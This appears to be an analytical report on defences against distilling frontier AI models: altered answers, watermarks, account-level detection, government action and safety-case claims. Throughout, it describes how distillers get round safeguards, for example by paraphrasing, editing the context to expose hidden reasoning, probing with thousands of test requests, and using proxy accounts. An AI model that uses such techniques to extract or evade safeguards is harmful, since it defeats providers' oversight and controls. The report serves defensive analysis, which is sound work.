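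Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems, at five strengths that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. In the original conditions, where the distiller made only as many requests as it had prompts, simple cleaning of the collected text lifted the student above its starting point at every strength. When the distiller could make at least twice as many requests as it had prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. Access to prefill added about five points, and with enough requests the student then recovered almost completely at all five strengths. The reported damage to the student could therefore be 40 per cent or only a few per cent, depending on what the distiller could do.

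One reason to assume a larger query budget is that the defence makes honest customers repeat their requests when they get wrong answers. If a defended model answers a question correctly half the time, an honest customer needs two attempts on average, and the provider can hardly allow a distiller fewer. The stronger the defence, the more repeat requests the provider must allow from everyone. Libon and colleagues calculated this budget for each defence strength, and at the higher settings it was enough for near-complete recovery.

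Repeat requests helped partly because the school problems had known answers, so the distiller could tell which replies to replace. A distiller collecting essays or advice on a laboratory procedure would find it much harder to identify the bad ones. But judging by the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, real distillers have far larger budgets than any in the test.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by modelling a contest between a teacher that must remain useful to customers and a student that can give more weight to the examples that teach it most. On both school and competition mathematics, defences that looked strong against a student that weighted all examples equally leaked substantially more when the student favoured the most useful ones. The paper also proposes Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less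 computation. It combines the teacher with a proxy student during generation and holds back the outputs most useful for distillation. Antidistillation sampling looked better than Product-of-Experts against the passive student, but its lead narrowed considerably against the adaptive one. Product-of-Experts also better preserved the quality of the reasoning that customers see.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on students that went on to reinforcement learning. The low, mild and high strengths they used cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The altered answers clearly hurt the students before reinforcement learning, but afterwards those trained on the low and mild versions almost caught up with one trained on normal answers, and all of them beat a student trained without a teacher. The damage lasted only at the high setting, where the teacher was too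 poor to be worth paying for. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

The test used a single student model with half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over exactly to a large model. But the distillers that providers worry about most are laboratories that already use reinforcement learning, so a defence whose effect disappears at that stage would do little to stop them.

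### Rewriting the reasoning

Antidistillation sampling changes an answer one token at a time, so it can leave odd text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher model finish its answer, then had a second language model rewrite the reasoning to make it less useful for training a student while keeping its meaning and the final answer. Another model proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers kept the ones that most reduced the performance of a set of proxy students.

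The best instructions reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent and left students below 20 per cent on both school and competition mathematics. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on the school problems and 22 per cent on the competition problems, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

No other defence described here hurts the student so much while appearing to harm customers so little, but the experiment's setup favoured it. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters, compared with the teacher's 7 billion. A company selling its best model has no better model to correct it, and a weaker rewriter might introduce errors. A second model also has to process every answer, which adds expense and delay.

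Ma and colleagues tried rewording the traces with an automatic paraphraser and giving more weight to the important steps, as a distiller might, but both left students even worse off. They didn't test reinforcement learning after distillation, and their paraphraser was fairly basic, so their result is much less settled than the one for antidistillation sampling, which looked similarly strong until other researchers tried harder to defeat it. A distiller that tests its student would also notice such a collapse in accuracy and might buy its answers elsewhere.

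*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) aims to alter answers without alerting the distiller. It changes only a few influential parts of each trace and keeps the rest coherent, so that the changes are hard to spot.

### Watermarks that identify a student

Rewriting can also mark a student without making it worse. Ma and colleagues had the rewriter insert a secret association between an arbitrary trigger phrase and an arbitrary target into 10 per cent of the traces. A student trained on enough of these traces learns the association. The provider can later prompt a suspect model with the trigger and check whether it responds with the target.

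With five test questions, the method identified an 8-billion-parameter Llama student in all 100 trials and a small Qwen student in 98. It identified a 3-billion-parameter Llama student in only 55, but 20 questions raised that to 99. The false-alarm rate for models that hadn't trained on the traces was at most 2 per cent, compared with at least 76 per cent for an older watermark based on swapping synonyms. The teacher's accuracy again rose slightly. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing the watermark. It remained detectable after each, and the students became worse at mathematics.

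A watermark can't prevent capability leakage, since the student model learns as usual and the provider finds out afterwards. But it could give outsiders evidence they now lack. If Anthropic had watermarked Claude's answers and deposited the watermark's details with a third party beforehand, anyone could have tested Kimi K3's public weights for it without trusting Anthropic's logs.

The tests covered only a distiller that used one teacher and didn't know the watermark. A laboratory that mixes answers from several companies with its own data would dilute the marked traces far below 10 per cent, and these results don't show how many are needed for detection. A detected watermark might also be ambiguous, because a model such as Inkling, which trained on data from Kimi K2.5, could conceivably pick up a watermark from Claude even if its builder had never sent Claude a request.

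### Changing the style

Ngo and Chattopadhyay looked for a less resource-intensive defence based on the teacher model's writing style. They drew on a 2025 finding by Philip Lippmann and Jie Yang that much of a distilled model's gain in reasoning comes from copying how its teacher lays out and phrases a solution. If so, writing correct answers in an erratic style should make them harder to learn from.

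They first collected pairs of answers to the same question, one plain and one in a chosen style. For each pair they compared the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer as it writes. The average difference gives a direction v̂ that stands for the style. While the model writes a defended answer, the provider adds some of that direction to its activations x:

x′ = x + α · ‖x‖ · v̂

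where ‖x‖ is the size of the activations, so that the push stays in proportion, and α sets its strength. The researchers used four styles and switched among them at random. One is informal thinking aloud, one opens with an irrelevant digression, one begins with a wrong attempt and then corrects it, and one uses dense jargon. In the last of these, the model began its answer to one school mathematics problem by considering the "pecuniary remittance inherent within the ontogenetic substrate".

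Student accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 12 per cent on mathematics and by much less on multiple-choice questions. The teacher's accuracy fell only slightly. Writing speed hardly changed, but the answers were longer, so the whole test took 18 per cent more time.

This defence wouldn't affect most customers, because Ngo and Chattopadhyay would apply it only to accounts that the provider already suspects of distillation. It would affect honest customers whom the provider flags by mistake, but they didn't measure how much. The provider would also need to catch a large majority of a distiller's traffic. Student models performed clearly worse only when at least 75 per cent of their training answers had the altered style, and at 50 per cent or less they did about as well as with no defence.

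The defence still worked after simple paraphrasing, but it failed when a capable language model rewrote the answers in a plain style. Student models then learned from the answers easily, and answers in some of the most disruptive styles became better training data, apparently because they were longer and held more detail. The rewriter was an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, which any serious distiller could run.

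### What a useful answer has to contain

Both Jiang and Javaheri et al. trace these failures to the same limit. A model's answers are valuable because they show what to do with a given question, and a student model learns exactly that. Javaheri et al. give the example of a proof, where a researcher may want every step to understand it and a distiller may want every step to train a model. If the provider leaves steps out, both are worse off. If it keeps the steps and changes only the wording, the distiller can usually reword them into text that teaches well. The reworded text doesn't have to match the original, as long as it helps the student solve harder problems than before.

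Bad answers can hurt customers more than distillers. A customer who asks one question and gets a wrong answer has paid for nothing useful, while a student model averages over thousands of answers and can learn from the good ones. This may be why the deliberate errors in Jiang's test hurt the teacher's customers more than its student.

The limit is weaker when customers don't need the part of the answer that the student learns from. A customer who wants only the price of the shirt loses nothing if the provider hides the division. The limit is strongest for programming, where the finished program contains the method, and none of Jiang's nine defences lowered the student's programming score by more than 3 per cent. An agent's commands are just as hard to hide, because many of them have to run on the customer's own computer. A student could also plausibly gain cyber skills from programming answers.

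Withholding a whole dangerous subject avoids much of the difficulty. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible where the danger justifies the loss to customers, and cite the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that hindered Zhipu. Such a restriction does not stop student models from learning skills from answers on the subjects that remain available.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

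Defenders reply that a method can be useful without being unbreakable. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe their method as a cheap deterrent that makes distillers pay for extra requests and data cleaning. Because the altered answers look genuine, a distiller may spend its money before discovering that they make poor training data. The extra requests may also make a distillation campaign easier to notice.

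Higher costs alone are unlikely to stop a company. On the assumptions used earlier, if a defence had doubled the number of requests needed, DeepSeek's July 2026 campaign would have cost $1.2 million to $6 million at list prices instead of $600,000 to $3 million. A project of about 10,000 examples, like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would still cost less than $6,000. Javaheri and colleagues add that processing the collected text is cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows it.

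The larger obstacle is being able to run that reinforcement learning at all. A small team that can afford only fine-tuning may be stuck with a damaged student, while a laboratory can repair the damage with further training. A provider could reasonably claim that response-level defences hinder distillers, as long as it specifies that it means small teams of this kind. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence whose effectiveness is overstated can be worse than none, because providers and policymakers then stop looking for a better one.

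Most of these tests used mathematics, and none used hazardous chemistry or biology. Those subjects have few reliable answer keys, so a distiller would find it harder to pick out bad answers and to reward good attempts during reinforcement learning. Altered answers might therefore do more lasting damage there than in mathematics. A provider could test this by repeating the experiment of Kaunismaa and colleagues with defended answers, then adding the further training that a capable distiller would use.

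## Finding and stopping distillation across accounts

An account-level defence compares requests across many accounts, identifies the accounts that probably belong to a distillation campaign, and restricts them. Other customers still get normal answers, which avoids many of the drawbacks of altering every reply. But distillers work hard to look like honest customers, which makes them difficult to identify.

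### Why one request looks innocent

AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest distillation.

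Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a distiller, and distillers send a certain kind of prompt three times as often as honest customers do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sender is a distiller after n such prompts are

odds after = odds before × 3ⁿ

One prompt raises the probability that an account is distilling from 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent, which is too low to justify action. Ten prompts raise it to about 86 per cent if each one is independent evidence, but often they aren't independent. An insurer that runs the same prompt over 50,000 claims has a good reason to repeat it, and its tenth request adds little evidence to the first. Repetition alone therefore can't distinguish a distiller from a company automating its paperwork.

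According to Help Net Security, the American agencies suggest several other signals, including accounts that run day and night without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. The agencies also suggest looking for groups of accounts that act in sync and for sudden changes in identifying details. In February, Anthropic described synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods, according to AI News. Each signal has innocent explanations, since companies schedule jobs overnight and colleagues share payment cards, so the signals are more convincing in combination.

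Distillers can weaken these signals by spreading their requests over more accounts. The averages below are based on the counts in Anthropic's September report and assume that the accounts in each campaign split the requests evenly.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | about 13 |
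| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | about 6 |

Moonshot's accounts made fewer requests than many office workers do. Their prompts were real questions that Moonshot passed on from people who thought they were using Kimi. One account would have been hard to identify from the volume or content of its requests, so Anthropic had to find what connected the accounts.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove all of the organisation's accounts at once. It also trains classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and when it is confident it has found one, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. Bans don't always stop the traffic. After Anthropic banned the main pool of accounts serving Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

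KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts. At Alibaba's peak rate, an operation would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's whole campaign in February.

### Checking who the customer is

A provider could avoid some of this investigation by controlling who gets an account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule makes access more expensive and gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account, but proxy services get around it by opening accounts in other countries. Most of the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

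When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. In February it also tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts. These measures work best against fake identities and less well against stolen API keys, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to a real company that would pass the checks.

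Providers can go further and sell sensitive abilities only to people they have vetted. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. The report can't include attempts that Anthropic failed to detect, but it is still some of the best evidence that restricting access works. However, restricting access limits revenue, and it would protect general skills only if Anthropic stopped selling its public models.

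Anthropic's experience with biology shows why it wants to vet users as well as use filters. In two cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, with largely therapeutic aims. Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let the work through, as intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably determine an expert's intentions from the text, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

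A vetted customer could still train a model on the answers. But a provider that knows a few hundred biology customers by name can limit how much each one buys, audit unusual use and enforce a contract, none of which is practical with thousands of anonymous accounts.

All these checks depend on records. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. Anthropic found researchers linked to hostile states abusing this option, and argues that providers have to keep some data to identify misuse. Hospitals and law firms also have good reasons to want their conversations deleted, so better detection may reduce privacy for honest customers.

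### What a provider can't see on its own

The most obvious gap is resold access. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour on a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A provider that treats such an account as one customer may miss a distiller whose traffic is mixed with other customers'. If the provider bans the account, the distiller can buy access through another.

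Distillers also divide their work among providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and intermediaries that remove information about the user. If the distiller in the earlier example sent two of its ten prompts to each of five providers, each provider would put the probability of distillation at only 0.09 per cent. If the providers combined their evidence, they could justify a probability of 86 per cent.

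The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers to share what they see. According to Help Net Security, this would include IP addresses, domains, the third-party services involved, and the volume and timing of requests. Companies could exchange most of this without sharing customers' conversations. Real campaigns are large enough for one provider to notice part of them, so the main benefit would probably be speed. If Anthropic bans a proxy network in the morning, OpenAI could look for the same network that afternoon. Cloud platforms have to take part because they resell the same models and may hold the only record of who the customer is.

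Sharing information between providers can do little to stop apps and routing services from saving and selling legitimate users' conversations, such as the Claude transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought. A laboratory that buys transcripts sends no requests for them to the model, so providers have no pattern to detect. Tom's Hardware considers such purchases much harder to prevent than direct distillation campaigns.

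Providers could require the apps and resellers that use their models not to sell conversations, and audit the larger ones. Privacy regulators might also help, since many of the people in those conversations never agreed to have them sold. Neither approach would cover users who sell or publish their own conversations. The imitation models of 2023 learned mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

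### What Anthropic's 99 per cent measures

Anthropic attributes the fall of 90 to 99 per cent that it announced in October to new methods, which work in three ways.

The first measure limits where Claude's hidden reasoning can be used. According to KultureGeek, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer edit certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Editing the context was a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' reasoning, which blocks the method that independent researchers demonstrated in July. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning. Because the editing rule covers only new accounts, older accounts may have become more valuable to distillers.

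The second is a pair of classifiers designed to detect direct and indirect attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack them, then fixed the weaknesses the teams found. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic considers the system "roughly as robust" as its defences against helping with biological weapons.

The third makes repeated attempts harder or more expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Charging should discourage anyone who pays their own bills, but it will deter proxy services that use stolen cards and keys less, because the charge may fall on the owner of the card or key.

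The figure covers reasoning tokens only. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the result. The measured fall is

measured fall = 1 − (detected extraction after / detected extraction before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillers took 110 units of reasoning a month from one provider, which detected 100 of them. After the provider adds new defences, it detects only 2 units a month, but distillers take another 20 undetected by a quieter method. Detected distillation has fallen by 98 per cent, while actual distillation from that provider has fallen by 80 per cent. If the distillers now also get 60 units a month from other providers or purchased transcripts, their total has fallen only from 110 to 82, or about 25 per cent.

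There are signs that laboratories switch to other models when one becomes harder to distil. Zhipu moved to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards got in its way, and The Information's unnamed sources said that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. Lambert notes in Interconnects that much distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which many APIs can do, although one tends to be best. He also thinks it is hard to know how much the Chinese laboratories used other American models untracked. A laboratory that moves to its second choice may get somewhat worse data, so the defence has a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the 99 per cent figure suggests.

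Even a true 99 per cent reduction might leave enough output to teach a dangerous skill. One per cent of Alibaba's 2026 collection would be about 3 billion tokens on the low estimate, or some 300 times the main training set in the chemistry experiment, though most of those tokens would concern other subjects.

Outside testers could check part of the claim. A hired team could try to extract reasoning with ordinary accounts and a fixed budget, before and after the defences change, and report the cost of each successful extraction. Other providers could report whether their suspicious traffic rose in the same weeks. Together, these reports would be much better evidence than Anthropic's count for judging whether the defences reduced distillation or moved it elsewhere.

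### Altering answers in secret

When a request is blocked, the distiller learns which technique to avoid. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the laboratory used those in a larger campaign.

This is the best argument for one of the agencies' three main recommendations, to "subtly alter responses" for customers a provider suspects of distillation. According to Help Net Security, a provider can do this by varying its responses, reducing the depth of reasoning, reaching correct answers by different routes, writing in an inconsistent style, or sending the customer to a less capable model without telling them. A distiller who doesn't notice keeps paying for poor training data and has no reason to change methods.

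The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a computation to hide the contribution of any one record. This is an odd choice against distillation because it preserves general patterns, which are what a student model is trained to learn. Enough noise to spoil those patterns would also spoil the answers for customers.

The benefit of secret changes depends on how well distillers check what they buy, and the agencies say Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. The provider also has to catch most of a distiller's traffic, at least three-quarters of it in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's experiments.

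Efforts to stop distillation can also harm honest customers, whom the provider may flag by mistake. Anthropic says its classifiers against extraction have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but when distillers are rare, even a rate that low can mean that many of the flagged requests are honest. Suppose a provider receives 10 million honest requests and 10,000 extraction attempts a day, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the attempts while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the honest requests. It would flag 9,500 requests correctly and 10,000 by mistake, so more than half of the flagged requests would be honest. A provider can reduce these errors by considering many requests together before it flags an account, but it can't eliminate them.

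A customer whose request is openly blocked can complain or use another service, but one who is secretly switched to a weaker model may never find out. The weaker model could give wrong answers, and the customer would be paying for a better model than they received. An engineer might approve a faulty calculation, or a small company might decide that the product is poor and cancel its subscription. Changing only the wording of an answer, or the route to the right answer, would do little harm.

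The agencies' advice that American providers secretly switch suspected distillers to a worse model also conflicts with honesty. Anthropic criticised Moonshot and DeepSeek for a similar substitution, secretly passing customers' requests to Claude. The motives differ, and a distiller has broken the provider's terms and has a weak claim to good service. But an honest customer flagged by mistake is treated much as Moonshot's customers were, except that the hidden model is worse.

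The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and independent evaluators when a provider changes its model's responses. This matters because an evaluation can look a lot like distillation. A tester may send thousands of similar prompts on one narrow skill from a new account at full speed. If the provider responded with a weaker model, the tester would underestimate what the real one can do, and a safety judgement based on the test would be wrong. Evaluators could avoid this by registering with the provider, but that would defeat the purpose for a researcher who uses an ordinary account to see what the public gets.

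Providers can keep some of the advantage without deceiving anyone. They can state in their terms that they may limit or change the service for accounts under investigation. Distillers would then know that the risk exists, but not which answers to distrust. Providers can also ask a suspected customer to verify their identity before changing anything, and reserve secret changes for organisations they have identified with confidence. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also recommend altering responses without notice for those organisations.

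### What governments have done

The White House's main step in 2026 was an April memo from Michael Kratsios, which Axios reports he sent to the heads of federal agencies shortly before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* says the administration planned to share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate against them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The joint advisory in September carried out part of the information-sharing plan. Sharing information could help with resold access in particular, because intelligence agencies may know about shell companies or data vendors that no provider could discover from its own logs. However, providers can ignore the advisory.

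Coordination between developers could raise antitrust problems, because American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause such problems, and a 2015 law created an antitrust exemption for it. Both were written to address hacking, and it is less clear that they cover sharing information about a paying customer who breaks a contract.

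Companies face less antitrust risk if they exchange technical indicators and each decides independently what to do. If they agreed to refuse a customer, it could look like a group boycott, especially because the customers they most want to exclude sell rival models. Antitrust law probably doesn't prevent the exchange the agencies recommend, but it may make cautious lawyers slow to approve it.

Congress has done less. Tom's Hardware reported in mid-September that efforts to legislate sanctions on companies that engage in malicious distillation had produced nothing official. The administration may not need a new law, since Treasury Secretary Bessent already threatened sanctions in July. A law signed in January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreign companies over significant theft of American trade secrets, but to use it the government would have to argue that answers a provider sells to the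 public are secret. That argument would be stronger for model reasoning that the provider tried to hide.

Sanctions would hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba has much to lose because its shares trade in New York and it has a cloud business abroad. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, in January 2025, but Anthropic says that Zhipu ran its distillation campaigns about a year and a half later. The list was designed to stop goods and software, and a laboratory needs neither to reach Claude through a proxy service. Sanctions also can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and imposing them requires confidence about who was behind traffic from shared accounts.

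The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, loosening and tightening the rules several times. These export controls can't stop fine-tuning on purchased answers, which takes little computing power. They could limit the reinforcement learning that follows, and with it a laboratory's ability to repair damaged data or surpass the teacher model. They also make purchased answers more attractive, because a laboratory short of chips has more to gain from reasoning produced on someone else's chips.

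Beijing has threatened unspecified countermeasures, which would make sanctions more harmful to American companies that do business in China. A Chinese ban on using foreign proxy services or buying leaked transcripts would be more effective than any American measure, because only Beijing has direct authority over the laboratories involved. It has made no concrete commitment to impose one, and its industry regulator has not publicly defined the line between ordinary use of a foreign model and organised collection of its outputs.

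## How a safety argument could state a claim about leakage

A safety case has to make a claim about the developer's own deployment, whereas sanctions and advisories target distillers. The claim should be precise enough that evidence could prove it wrong. The nearest published example is in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which describes how the company tested whether its defences stop student models from improving.

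### Anthropic's test of its own defences

Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company considers the risks from all its models, including those it uses only internally, low enough for it to carry on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, recounts that the August edition repeats the company's worry that distilled models lack the original's safeguards. The August edition defines a distillation attack as unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's transcripts to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions and breaks Anthropic's usage policy.

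That definition is too narrow because it leaves out a company in an approved country that buys the model's answers under its own name, and perhaps a laboratory that buys old conversations from a data vendor. A safety case would do better to define the problem by what the student model can do, regardless of how its developer got the data.

According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of agents in programming, offensive hacking or biology. In Anthropic's fine-tuning test on live-service transcripts, the defences clearly reduced such gains in programming and hacking but had mixed results in biology.

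One defence replaces the model's hidden reasoning with a summary, which Anthropic has done by default since Claude Opus 4. The other covers connector text, the comments an agent writes between tool calls. When such a passage is between 50 and 500 tokens long, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. Passages outside that range apparently go through unchanged, so a distiller could try to make the agent write longer ones. Mowshowitz points out that honest customers also see less of what their agent is doing.

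For the result to support a safety claim, several further things would have to be true:

- Ordinary customers' transcripts would have to teach about as well as a distiller's. But a distiller picks its questions to teach, and in the *s1* experiment 1,000 well-chosen examples taught a student almost as much as 59,000.
- Further training would have to leave the result intact. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage that altered answers did to their students.
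- The gain that remained would have to be small enough. Cutting a gain from 40 points to 20 is a clear reduction, and so is cutting it from 10 to 5, but only the second might keep a student below a danger threshold.
- Distillers would have to be unable to get around the defences. Anthropic itself described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts.

As of mid-July the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that most of the requests Moonshot relayed to Claude went to Opus. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, a bug also weakened the rewriting on one of the services that offered it.

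The volume criterion is also a problem. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used only about 5,000 questions and answers, yet its student models improved at weapons tasks. Under Anthropic's definition, the same distillation by an attacker would not count as a successful attack because the collection was too small.

### Where distillation sits in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) devotes a chapter to each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. Each chapter describes the threat, the company's protections and the remaining risk. None of the headings mentions distillation. A final chapter on general matters includes about a page on "acceleration dynamics", which Anthropic later described as a discussion of how its work might speed up AI development overall (quoted in the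 online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*).

In August, distillation got its own heading under acceleration dynamics. That is progress, but it keeps leakage apart from the four dangers that receive a risk rating. One of these is the threat from individuals or small groups who want a known chemical or biological weapon. In February, Anthropic's main protections against this threat, such as filters and access controls, all operated on its own side of the API. If a student model could give the help these protections are meant to block, that leakage would belong in the chapter on this threat, where it might change the rating.

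For each danger covered in its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the risk its systems add beyond that of other developers' systems, and also the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is useful for leakage because it addresses the problem of several companies each claiming that a distiller could have learned the same things elsewhere. Anthropic could estimate what a student model would gain if every leading provider sold answers on the same terms as Anthropic, and report the result alongside its own marginal contribution.

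### What other frameworks leave out

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, and for security controls to protect the weights. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels to protect against weight theft and requires a safety case before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act, covers unauthorised access and model theft. None of the three calls for developers to measure what a student model could learn from the answers they sell.

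A regulator could still interpret some of these texts as imposing such a duty. For example, fake accounts might count as unauthorised access under the European code, though answers bought without deception would not. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harms that can spread along the value chain, which could plausibly include harm through student models.

Two of the frameworks also contain rules that make leakage matter more. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model. A student model trained on a company's outputs could therefore help create the conditions that allow the company to relax its own protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would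 keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Neither rule distinguishes a rival that caught up independently from one that learned from the company's outputs.

Developers know about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, warned in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that copying a frontier model's abilities without its safety measures raises the risk of misuse. But there is no test that a developer has to pass.

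### A limit on what one actor can collect

The simplest claim a developer could make is that no single actor can obtain more than N answers from a model in a given period. Such a limit might help because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its builder obtains and partly on the available computing power.

The claim needs exact definitions of an actor, an answer and a period. A limit per account means little when one laboratory runs thousands of accounts, so "actor" would have to cover everyone who pools data. The claim also has to specify the API features it assumes, since the value of an answer depends on what the API returns with it. Libon and colleagues suggest that a threat model can represent account-level defences as a limit on the number of requests, which also depends on the distiller's budget and ability to evade those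 defences.

Logs of detected campaigns can't support such a limit alone, because they leave out the campaigns that succeeded unnoticed. A developer could hire a red team to run test campaigns through ordinary accounts and resellers, without telling the staff who look for distillation. Suppose it runs n independent campaigns and the staff stop every one before it reaches N answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance m that a similar campaign would get through is then at most

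m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a red team ran twenty campaigns and the defences stopped them all, m could still be as high as 14 per cent. A distiller that made ten independent attempts, each with a 14 per cent chance of success, would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit on m to 1 per cent, the defences would have to stop 299 campaigns out of 299. Even that result would probably overstate how well the defences work, because a hired team can't use stolen cards or keys and may not think of the methods that a real laboratory would use.

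Discovering one campaign that exceeded N, or a channel that the developer hadn't counted, would defeat the claim. Anthropic disclosed a large channel of this kind in August, though in connection with a different failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated and wrote data for the company through outside vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology. They exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models, rud.is reports, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

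Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the company acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Nobody has suggested that these contractors were distilling Claude, but their traffic was almost as large as the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, so a limit that counted only paying customers would have missed a great deal of traffic.

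Vetted access can fail in the same way. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general sale. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and reviewed the logs. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that anyone used the key for biological weapons, and considers distillation by far the greater worry.

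### What 16 million exchanges show about volume

In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. If its defences had cut that volume by 99 per cent, the best figure Anthropic gave in October for its newer methods, 160,000 exchanges would have remained. That is 32 times the 5,000 examples in the chemistry experiment. Getting down to 5,000 would have required a cut of 99.97 per cent, or about 99.997 per cent for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

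Limits on each account would not help much either. At 670 exchanges per account, a distiller needs eight accounts to collect 5,000. If the provider capped every account at 100 exchanges, the distiller would need 50. Banning 99 per cent of the 24,000 accounts would still leave 240, which is more than enough in either case.

A percentage reduction is a poor form for a safety claim because the number of exchanges left depends on how many the distiller was collecting before. It also hides differences between distillers. A 99 per cent cut to the February counts would leave MiniMax about 130,000 exchanges, Moonshot 34,000 and DeepSeek 1,500. Only DeepSeek would fall below 5,000, so the average cut wouldn't establish a limit on any one distiller.

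The comparison doesn't show that 160,000 exchanges would be enough to build a dangerous model. The 5,000 examples were complete answers to chemistry questions, averaging just under 2,000 tokens, on a subject close to the weapons tasks. Most of the laboratories' exchanges were about other things, and many were single steps in a longer task. Whether the remaining traffic passes Anthropic's criterion depends on how long the tasks are. If an agent takes 50 exchanges to finish a task, 160,000 exchanges make only 3,200 complete transcripts, below the 10,000 in Anthropic's definition of success. If it takes fewer than 16, they make more than 10,000.

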